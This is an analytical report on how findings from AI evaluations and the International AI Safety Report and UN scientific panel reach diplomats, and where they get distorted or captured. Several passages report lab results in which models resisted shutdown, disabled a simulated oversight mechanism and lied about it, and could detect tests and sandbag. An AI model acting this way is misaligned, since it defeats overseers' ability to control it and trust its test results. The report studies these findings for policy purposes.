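# How technical AI safety knowledge reaches international negotiations

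## What technical knowledge is at stake, and where do states negotiate about AI?

In international negotiations about artificial intelligence (AI), governments try to agree on principles, rules or shared procedures for developing and using AI systems. These negotiations have multiplied since 2023. Most negotiators are diplomats and ministry officials, few of whom could test an AI model themselves. Most countries, including many advanced economies, also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly in February 2026. Delegates therefore depend on others to tell them what the systems can do, how they fail and how far anyone can trust the tests.

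### What the tests measure

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a standard evaluation that researchers run on many models to compare their scores. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions. The best models answered 36% of them correctly in 2023 and about 95% by the spring of 2026.

Quizzes are a poor measure of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal using tools such as a web browser. Evaluators often estimate an agent's time horizon instead. This is the length of task that the agent completes at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The UN Panel cites one study in which the time horizon doubled every four to seven months for certain software tasks.

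Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and an alignment finding is evidence about whether a system does so. In laboratory experiments, models have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Such results show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use, because experimenters usually design the situation to provoke it.

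A safeguard test checks whether a developer's protections on a model hold up when someone tries to misuse it. Testers might ask for help with a fraud and, if the model refuses, ask again in another language. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, so a delegate from a country where people speak such a language learns little from a good result in English. The UN Panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language, which safeguards designed for other users may not cover. If a developer lets anyone download a model, users can retrain it to remove the safeguards, so the test result applies only to the version that the testers had.

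### Why the results are hard to read

If a model's training text includes a test's questions and answers, the model may reproduce the answers without being able to solve similar problems, in which case its score overstates its ability. Testers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent this problem, which is called contamination.

Benchmarks can also saturate, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the benchmark can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. GPQA Diamond is close to that point, and FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, is approaching it. According to the UN Panel's report, published in July 2026, the leading FrontierMath score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, put it at 94% by September, so a diplomat who quoted the Panel's figure that autumn was using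 an outdated score.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Models can also deceive, and the UN Panel warns that the two abilities together would let a model deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills, either because people told it to or of its own accord. A reassuring result could therefore mean that the model lacks the skill or that it recognised the test and underperformed.

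Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, while evaluation awareness can make a dangerous model look harmless, so a negotiator cannot correct for these errors by discounting every result by a fixed amount. Better methods exist, but they cost more or need more access. Testers can have a model complete a task in a working software environment, which is expensive to build. They can also look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but outsiders can do this with a closed commercial model only if its developer gives them access.

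### The forums and their legal weight

States negotiate about AI in at least six settings, and only two of them rest on a treaty.

| Forum | Who takes part | Does its output bind? |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments that the host invites, with companies and researchers | No, declarations are political promises |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states, with companies, academics and civil society | No |
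| G7 | Seven large advanced economies and the EU, with guests | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | European states and others that choose to join | Yes, for states that ratify it |
| US–China talks | The two governments | No, the two sides have agreed to talk and to set up an incident channel |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members by November 2026 | The founding agreement does, for states that ratify it |

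The first summit was held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, followed by summits in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement from BAKOM, Switzerland's communications office. Fabiola Gianotti, a scientist who ran the physics laboratory CERN for two terms, has a leading role as the Swiss government's delegate for the summit. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, Swissinfo reported.

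The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance holds its second session in New York in May 2027, before the Geneva meeting. The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the UN Panel with one resolution in August 2025, and the Panel's reports are meant to inform the Dialogue's discussions. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes both bodies as "mostly powerless". They have no means of enforcement, and military AI is outside their remit, but the paper adds that non-binding norms can still carry force.

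Six months of consultations before the Dialogue's first session in July 2026 drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning helping poorer countries acquire skills, data and computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that most other groups put safety first. Technical findings about dangerous models are thus presented to many delegates who came for other reasons.

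The G7 works by declaration, and its leaders adopted nine at Évian in June 2026. A month earlier, officials had updated the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme under which AI developers report how they manage risks. The leaders' texts did not mention it, which shows that a forum's technical work can stop at the level of officials.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no technical limits for particular models and does not cover national defence. It requires five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

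Washington and Beijing agreed on a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, but they described the dialogue differently. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round in November. The two descriptions are closer than they look because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. But researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so a reader who knows only that usage would think the American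 text covers a much narrower subject.

China has also set up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China was the first to ratify it, in November, Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the state news agency in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. The agreement provides for a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists capacity-building first among the organisation's priorities.

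How much the organisation will ask of its members remains unclear. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed policy discussion where speakers saw it as an exercise in optics, without clear commitments and with few African participants. The speakers were wrong at least about Africa, because SESEC lists ten African states among the 29 original signatories.

### How a joint text comes about

The procedure for negotiating a text is much older than AI and varies little between forums. The host government, a chair or a secretariat writes a first draft, delegations send comments, and the drafter revises. Wording still in dispute goes into square brackets. For example, a draft sentence on testing might read: "Evaluations [cannot] [may not always] establish that a model is safe." Negotiators then trade concessions on the bracketed wording until no brackets remain. The meeting adopts the text, usually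 by consensus, which gives a single delegation that holds out considerable power. If the text is a treaty, states must then sign and ratify it.

Technical advice is most likely to influence a text before the first draft is written. The drafters decide which findings appear, and keeping a sentence in a draft is much easier than getting one added later.

Technical knowledge can also enter through comments on a draft, if a foreign ministry sends the draft to people who understand it. A specialist can point out that a phrase such as "testing ensures safety" overstates what any test can show. Reviewing a draft takes staff, and the deadline is often short. The UN Panel cites a UN trade body's count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. These countries have hardly any chance to contribute technical knowledge this way.

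Once negotiators have put disputed wording in brackets, an expert can help only if a delegation has one in the room or on the phone. At that stage, the expert is most useful for checking whether the compromise is still true. In the imaginary sentence, "cannot" and "may not always" make different claims about the state of the science, but a tired negotiator may well treat them as stronger and weaker versions of the same claim. Advisers have no role left at the adoption stage.

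### Four channels

Knowledge reaches the drafters in four main ways. Scientific panels review the research and publish summaries for governments. The UN Panel does this, and so does the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Britain commissioned after Bletchley and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, advise their own states on what they find. Individuals carry knowledge in person, through a secondment (a temporary posting, say from a university to a ministry) or through unofficial dialogues between experts who do not speak for their governments. Companies brief officials and leaders directly, as they could at a working lunch at Évian.

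The four are not fully independent of one another. Companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them, and government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share, as the UN Panel points out. A panel, an institute and a company lobbyist may agree because all three rely on the same company's data.

### Distortion and capture

Distortion here means any change in a finding's content, strength or uncertainty between the research and the negotiating text, whatever its cause. It can result from haste, translation or an honest wish for a shorter sentence. Capture is the narrower case in which the distortion serves a company or state that supplies, funds or selects the evidence. Showing capture requires showing the change, the party's benefit and its role in the evidence. For instance, Chatham House reports worries that the UN office supporting the UN Panel will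 depend on voluntary funding, some of it from technology firms. Those worries are a reason to look for capture, but they don't show that it has occurred.

The background guide that Tanner and colleagues wrote for participants in a policy dialogue contains a small distortion. The UN Panel had cited one study of certain software tasks, but Tanner and colleagues write that agents' "software task capacity" doubles every four to seven months. They mention neither the single study nor the limit to certain tasks, which removes the uncertainty. The guide's publisher, the Brookings Institution, lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its donors, but nothing suggests that the change was made for their benefit, and brevity is enough to explain it.

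Lost uncertainty is one of five forms of distortion that matter in negotiations. Omission is the simplest form. For example, states might praise testing in a declaration without mentioning that models can detect when they are being tested.

Smoothing the wording of findings can also hide disagreement. On jobs, the UN Panel reports both a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in AI-exposed occupations and Danish data that show almost no effect. A sentence saying that AI is changing labour markets would offend nobody but would leave out the conflict between the two results.

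When negotiators replace a finding with a more convenient fact, the change is harder to spot because the new fact is true and the paragraph still looks scientific. Delegates who cannot agree on whether anyone can reliably control AI agents might settle for a sentence on how unevenly computing power is spread, with 75% of the capacity of the largest AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China. That sentence would suit the many governments that put capacity-building first.

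The last form is selection by the supplier, which happens before any scientist or diplomat outside the company sees the evidence. If a developer shares five reassuring evaluations and withholds a sixth, everyone who later uses them can report the five accurately and the sixth will still be missing. Comparing the negotiated text with the published research won't reveal the omission, because the sixth result is in neither.

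## How is the International AI Safety Report written, and what part do governments play?

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) and its risks. The governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support the report. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chairs it. The first version appeared in May 2024, almost two years before the UN appointed its own panel. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but governments do not approve the text, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

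### From commission to publication

The UK government published the rules for writing the report in February 2024 and, when announcing them, named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration. Government delegates must agree to every sentence of an IPCC summary for policymakers, the short version of an assessment. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) instead gives the chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording.

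Britain wrote these rules for the first report and intended to review them before any later one. The second full report, of February 2026, followed much the same process. A team of more than 30 writers, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, produced early drafts, and outside specialists commented on them. The team then sent a combined draft to a group of senior researchers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to an Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate", according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

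The government nominees review the same draft as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and 16 other organisations on the industry list. The 2024 rules also entitle the nominees to see a near-final version, and any nominee who still disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. If the nominees cannot reach consensus, the chair decides.

A secretariat runs this process, and most of its staff work at the UK AI Security Institute. The 2026 edition lists nine staff there and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio works. They convene the nominees, collate their comments and coordinate the resulting edits. They also advise the chair on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the text suitable for a policy audience. This work gives the secretariat some influence, because the way it condenses some thirty sets of comments affects how serious each objection looks to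 the chair.

### Who the governments send

For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) each had a nominee. The nominees give "technical feedback only", though not all of them are technical people. In July 2025, the member list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page included academics from Brazil, Chile and China, the chief technology officer of Sony Group for Japan, and a Turkish director general for EU and foreign relations. Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone. Bengio had kept company representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but Japan's nominee was from Sony then too.

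Nominees also commit to promoting the findings in their own countries. An official who has read two drafts can explain the findings to colleagues in the ministry well before a summit. A government that leaves its seat empty, or fills it with someone who has no link to its negotiators, loses most of that benefit.

The report's panel has nominees from 29 countries and three international organisations, but their role is limited, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The launch announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes the report as "backed by" a panel with nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which a quick reader will take to mean that over 30 countries endorse the findings.

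### What governments asked to change

The public record contains little about what the nominees requested. The 2024 rules do not require the secretariat to publish their comments. The interim report has an appendix for differing views, but only Ciarán Seoighe, a senior official at Ireland's research funding agency, used it.

Seoighe objected that the tone was excessively negative. He argued that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did, which would reduce the report's effect on them. He also wanted future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, the information ecosystem and democratic processes. He considered it a significant omission that the report did not discuss human rights assessments, which developers could carry out before they build or release a system. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024)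 printed these objections without a reply.

The next edition seems to address the complaint about tone. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) ends its key findings by warning against fatalism and saying that people's choices will determine what becomes of AI. The interim report made the same point more mildly, so the change may not be due to Ireland. The request on human rights was less successful, since the 2026 edition leaves that subject to other bodies.

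Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 edition lists an appendix of differing views in its contents. Outsiders cannot tell whether the nominees settled their disagreements in meetings or let them drop, and cannot trace a sentence back to a government's request. Bengio did credit the nominees with helping to shape the interim report's scope at the start. Their influence is probably greatest at that stage, for the same reason that advice on a declaration counts most before the first draft.

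### The United States and the 2026 edition

Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce was the American nominee for the interim report and the 2025 edition. By July 2025 Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, had replaced him. The 2026 edition still lists a nominee from China but none from the United States. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and it is unclear whether the US government disliked the content or was simply retreating from international agreements. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

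The rules do not provide for signatures, so refusing to "sign" presumably meant that the country's name came off the list, and publication went ahead. In a body that works by consensus, the same refusal could have blocked the text or led to changes in it.

The report still drew on American expertise after the US nominee left. Researchers at Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Stanford helped write it, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft. The loss is political, because the government of the country with the most leading developers no longer backs the process, and its negotiators can point this out whenever another delegation quotes the report.

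### Editions and summits

| Edition | Date | Summit | Experts involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | 75 |
| First full report | January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 | 96 |
| Two key updates | Autumn 2025 | None | Not comparable |
| Second full report | February 2026 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Over 100 |

Each of the three main editions came out for a summit, with a foreword by a minister from the host country. Governments state their own views only in these forewords, which do not always match the report's scientific content. In the 2026 edition, the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists concentration of power among the challenges reviewed, but the table of contents has no section on it. He also calls for fair access to computing power and data, which is a political aim rather than a finding.

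Timing the report's publication for a summit guarantees it attention, but the report comes late for the people who draft the declaration. The 2026 edition appeared on 3 February, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. By that point, a host has normally circulated a draft. A government with an active nominee has an advantage because its nominee saw the findings before publication.

The schedule also means that the evidence is slightly old by publication. Writing for the 2025 edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out on 29 January 2025, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach until recently. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained abilities since the team assessed the risks. The team published the two key updates in autumn 2025 because a yearly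 report could not keep up with advances in AI.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio calls the policymaker's side of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems acquire new abilities quickly, while evidence about the resulting harm accumulates slowly. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may lock in a measure that is ineffective or harmful. If it waits for strong evidence, the harm may arrive before society is ready, and by then it may sometimes be too late for any remedy.

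The 2025 edition describes two approaches that may ease the dilemma. One is for companies or governments to agree in advance which new evidence will trigger which safeguard, so that the response is already settled when the evidence arrives. The other is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, which puts the burden of proof on the party that knows the model best. Both approaches depend on tests, which can give misleading results if a model detects that it is being tested.

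In a negotiation, delegations that want rules can use the dilemma to point to the risks of waiting, and those that oppose rules can use it to point to the risks of acting too soon. Bengio and his team do not weigh these risks against each other, because doing so would come close to recommending a policy. They leave that judgement to governments, which still have to make it even after mentioning the dilemma in a declaration.

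### A worked example: help with biological weapons

For biological weapons, the question is how much "uplift" an AI system provides, meaning how much better people perform a task with the system than without it. The comparison group usually has only the internet.

In May 2024, tests showed that laboratory plans written with a language model were not significantly better than plans compiled from the internet. By January 2025 the assessment had changed, largely because of OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. Evaluators rated o1's plans for producing biological threats above those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time. OpenAI raised its own rating of the model's biological risk from low to medium, though it had not tested whether o1 helped novices. Bengio reported that the credibility of the risk was substantially debated because nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work under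 a model's instructions.

The first key update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), warned that AI systems could soon help users develop biological weapons, but called the evidence "limited and contested".

The 2026 edition has stronger evidence. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In a new uplift study, models without safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used older models. Bengio and colleagues still describe the evidence on real-world uplift as mixed and ask for larger studies.

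The disagreement has changed with the evidence. In 2024, researchers could doubt that a model offered anything a search engine didn't. By 2026, they mostly disagreed about whether a model's help matters in practice, since a novice must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or turns novices into attackers.

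Researchers cannot easily settle the matter in public. An experiment with real weapons work might breach the Biological Weapons Convention or national security law, so researchers use harmless procedures instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. Some delegations in a negotiation may therefore know more about this risk than others can learn from the report.

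OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. An official summarizing the 2026 account in a hurry could mislead a negotiator by writing that the companies "found" the models would help.

The other feature is that the new uplift study comes from Anthropic, but the sentence that reports it does not name the company. A reader has to notice an asterisk beside the reference number, which marks work published by an AI company or written largely by its employees. Anthropic's interests are mixed, since a finding of danger invites regulation but also advertises a powerful model and a careful developer. The study's origin does not prove capture, but a delegate who relies on the study should know who ran it.

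### Loss of control: the wording of a disagreement

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The 2025 edition divides expert opinion into three camps: those who find it implausible, those who think it likely, and those who give it a modest likelihood but worry because it would be so severe. The 2026 summary describes two groups, those who consider the scenarios implausible and those who consider them likely enough to merit attention. It no longer separately lists the experts who think loss of control is likely.

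The new wording is accurate, and the 2026 edition explains better why experts disagree. They have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will behave and how people will deploy them. But a diplomat who reads only the later summary would not learn that some experts expect the outcome to occur. This smoothing happened even though no government had the power to edit the text.

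The experimental evidence grew between the 2025 and 2026 reports. The main evidence in 2025 was an outside evaluation of o1, which found that the model had the basic abilities needed for simple attempts to evade oversight. The 2026 report cited laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

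Both editions state that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. That judgement is based on evidence published before December 2025, and partly on how quickly AI agents lost track of long tasks. At that time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December 2026, they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a negotiator should not quote the judgement as current.

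### Objections and replies

The 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. The 2026 edition drops these sections because the team narrowed its focus to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities". This leaves out what Seoighe had asked for, as well as the gap between rich and poor countries, which is close to the concerns of the many governments that rank capacity-building first.

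Bengio replies that the team consulted widely before narrowing the scope, that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN Panel can cover the wider effects. This division is sensible for people who read both reports. But the UN Panel had not yet published a report in February 2026, so negotiators in New Delhi had to rely on the previous year's edition of the Safety Report for the omitted subjects.

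A different worry is that other states have to trust Britain, as host, not to influence the findings. Britain commissioned the report, owns the copyright and employs most of the secretariat. Its AI Security Institute also supplies some of the evidence, including tests of whether models can copy themselves to new computers. In reply, Bengio points out that Britain agreed to the writers' complete independence. According to the UK government (2025), Britain also agreed with the participating countries to run the secretariat only until they find it a long-term international home. A year later, the secretariat had not moved. Nothing on record suggests that Britain has distorted a finding.

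As chair, Bengio has the final say on every sentence, so a sceptic has reason to ask whether the report favours his views. He has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence, a fear that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, dismisses. Bengio also founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI without goals of its own, and the 2026 edition mentions that approach among the possible remedies for misaligned systems. The title pages disclose his affiliation with LawZero.

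The range of contributors partly guards against Bengio's fears skewing the report. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who have argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly, contributed to the 2026 edition as a writer and a senior adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share many of Bengio's fears, were also senior advisers. The text also offers some evidence that Bengio did not want to exaggerate the danger, since mention of the experts who think loss of control is likely was dropped from the summary.

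## How independent is the United Nations scientific panel on AI?

Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The UN General Assembly created the Panel and appointed its 40 members, so it is formally much closer to governments than the International AI Safety Report is. But governments have no formal role in writing or reviewing the Panel's drafts, whereas they do review the International AI Safety Report. The Panel's independence depends mostly on who picked its members, who funds its work, who helps write the text and where the evidence comes from.

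### What the negotiators wanted

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the Panel and the Global Dialogue, by consensus on 26 August 2025. Tony Oweke gives a participant's account of the talks in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, so his account comes from one side of the negotiations.

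The developing countries wanted a limited link that would let governments guide the Panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the Panel. Oweke argues for a link because policymakers may find a panel's work irrelevant if it has no contact with governments. In the IPCC, governments help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, but an assessment takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The richer countries mostly prevailed. Little of the developing countries' proposal seems to remain beyond a commitment in the selection criteria to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states.

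Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should keep its distance from large technology companies. Oweke argues that industry pays for much AI research and that this favours commercial applications over work on AI's effects on society.

Business got one of the things it asked for. The first draft of the resolution, from March 2025, had the Panel "undertaking analysis" and identifying biases in models. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) asked for a clear statement that the Panel would do no new research and would only condense existing knowledge. The Panel's final mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research. Governments may have wanted this limit anyway to save time and money, so lobbying did not necessarily cause the change. Because the Panel is limited to existing research, it has to rely on other people's evaluations, and people who work for the developers often carry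 out the evaluations of the most capable models.

Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself. UN agencies compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donor money, and according to Oweke they lobby governments to write texts in their favour. Negotiators therefore wanted to limit the UN to administration and logistics. They did not want to put the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in charge of the secretariat and preferred to draw on a working group of many agencies. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, but staff from other agencies take part, which gives the states the broader expertise they had asked for.

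The resolution does not explain how the Panel should write its rules of procedure, because the negotiating states could not agree on a full set of principles and settled for a vague text. In the IPCC, a meeting of all member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest, prepare reports and take decisions. On the AI Panel, the officers (two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs) must both write and apply the rules. This prevents any government from shaping the rules to suit itself, but it also means that the officers write the conflict-of-interest rules they will have to follow.

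### Choosing forty people

During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an open call for candidates, a list drawn up by the Secretary-General, and a central committee of experts "with no direct ties to either industry or government." The UN used an open call and a list drawn up by the Secretary-General, but did not limit the committee to experts without such ties.

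The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the UN Panel's *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reported. Because the panel had 40 seats, the General Assembly could accept or reject the list but had no extra candidates to choose from. The selectors looked for expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes, but the FAQ does not explain how they narrowed the applicants to 40. The members are 19 women and 21 men. No more than two share a nationality, and China, Germany and the United States have two each.

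The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate objected to the institution more than to the candidates, arguing that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence and that governing AI was not a matter for the UN to dictate. Guterres, by contrast, told reporters that the Panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). The United States also did not back the International AI Safety Report, which came out the same month. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still serve on the UN Panel because members sit in a personal capacity.

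By Oweke's count, four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. He therefore doubts that the Panel can stay independent of the industry, and adds that some of these companies have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Four members are too few to outvote the rest, but they could have more influence in a small drafting group. A member who has worked on a frontier model may be the only one in the group who knows how developers train and test it, and the others may well defer to that person. That knowledge is also the best argument for having company researchers on the Panel.

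The EU set a different rule for its own scientific panel on AI. Its experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models (European Union, 2025), so a researcher employed by one would not meet the standard. Oweke's count also leaves out companies outside the United States and looser ties such as shareholdings, research grants and former jobs.

Governments have ties to members too. *Panel Members*, a page on the Panel's website, lists government and international organisations among the members' backgrounds, a category that the FAQ omits. Three members are research partners in a programme that IDRC, Canada's development research agency, runs with the British Foreign Office, according to its announcement *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel*. Most academics have research grants, and accepting one does not mean taking instructions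 from the funder. Members serve "in a personal capacity", meaning that they represent nobody, but delegates cannot learn from that phrase who funds a member's laboratory. According to Citizen Portal, a UN official told reporters that members are not paid for their work on the Panel. They therefore continue to depend on their employers and funders.

### Three months to write a report

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. According to the UN Panel, they worked for three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The UN Panel says consultation with external experts will follow the report, whereas the Safety Report's outside reviewers see drafts. The members called their report preliminary, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN Panel's press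 release of 1 July 2026.

The document shows signs of haste. The reference list has 386 entries, but at least ten works appear twice. The disclaimer affirms the members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Such slips suggest that several groups wrote separate parts and had little time to merge them, though the slips do not make a finding wrong. The website offers the full report only in English and French, so delegates who read neither must rely on the executive summary, which is available in all six UN languages.

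The International AI Safety Report 2026 is one of the works listed twice, and its chair also co-chairs the panel that cites it. Experts naturally cite their own work, and other members, including Bernhard Schölkopf and Sonia Livingstone, appear in the list too. But a negotiator who finds the same claim in both reports should check whether one took it from the other before treating them as independent confirmation.

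The Panel's members had help from three people at the United Nations University, who supported the editing and drafting, and from nine rapporteurs from other UN bodies, including three from UNESCO and two from the International Telecommunication Union. The report states in a note that the three from the university reported to the Panel on content, but it gives no such assurance about the rapporteurs. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but it may give "other substantive support" when the Panel asks for it. This goes beyond the administrative role that governments had in mind, if Oweke's account is right. There is no sign that the agencies used their access to promote themselves, and critics complain that the report makes too little of UNESCO's own recommendation on the ethics of AI.

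Funding was a problem from the start. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, was to support the Panel "within existing resources". At a press conference, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting asked Guterres how the UN could do that when it was running out of money. Guterres said he was sure there would be many ways to find funding, according to the UN transcript.

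The report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which originated with eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and credits them with making the Panel's work possible. It gives no amounts or conditions. Chatham House had reported worries that the Panel would depend on voluntary money, and it now does, although none of the funders listed is a technology company. The office that coordinates support for the scientists also seeks funding, with two of its staff handling fundraising and logistics for the Panel.

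Governments had little opportunity to interfere with the text of the Panel's report. The General Assembly held an informal briefing on the Panel on 19 June (transcribed from a recording in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026), but nothing on record suggests that a delegation asked for changes. The report's disclaimer gives the Panel full discretion over the content.

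States also shaped the report's content through the mandate, which they agreed on before the Panel had any members. Resolution 79/325 limits the Panel to the non-military domain, so the report does not cover autonomous weapons. The members also treat the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside their remit where it concerns the military domain. These exclusions are omissions in the sense used earlier, but the report explains them openly. Delegates can find more evidence on AI and biological weapons in the Safety Report.

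### Testing the critics' case

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), of the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, published the most detailed criticism so far, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a week after the report came out. They argue that readers cannot tell whether the Panel is independent, because it explains neither how it manages interests nor how it reaches conclusions. They do not accuse the Panel of capture.

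The critics have some connections to the Panel themselves. Virginia Dignum disclosed that she had belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. She did not mention in that disclosure that she and Jason Tucker had also sent the UN a submission on how the Panel should work, *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025). They may know the subject better as a result, but they may also prefer their own design. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, disclosed that it has received grants from the Omidyar Network, which also supports the Panel. That funding evidently did not stop it from publishing the criticism.

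The Panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, and Tucker and colleagues object that the report presents a broad consensus and plays down disagreement. They quote it as saying that "no member endorses every point", but the actual wording is that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". The misquotation makes the members sound more divided than the report does, since the original would be true even if all 40 agreed with everything.

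The objection is partly right. The report presents conflicting studies, for instance on employment in the United States and Denmark, but it does not show where the members disagreed with one another or how they settled it. Unlike the interim Safety Report, it has no appendix for dissent, so a diplomat can't distinguish a finding that all 40 members support from one that a large minority disputes.

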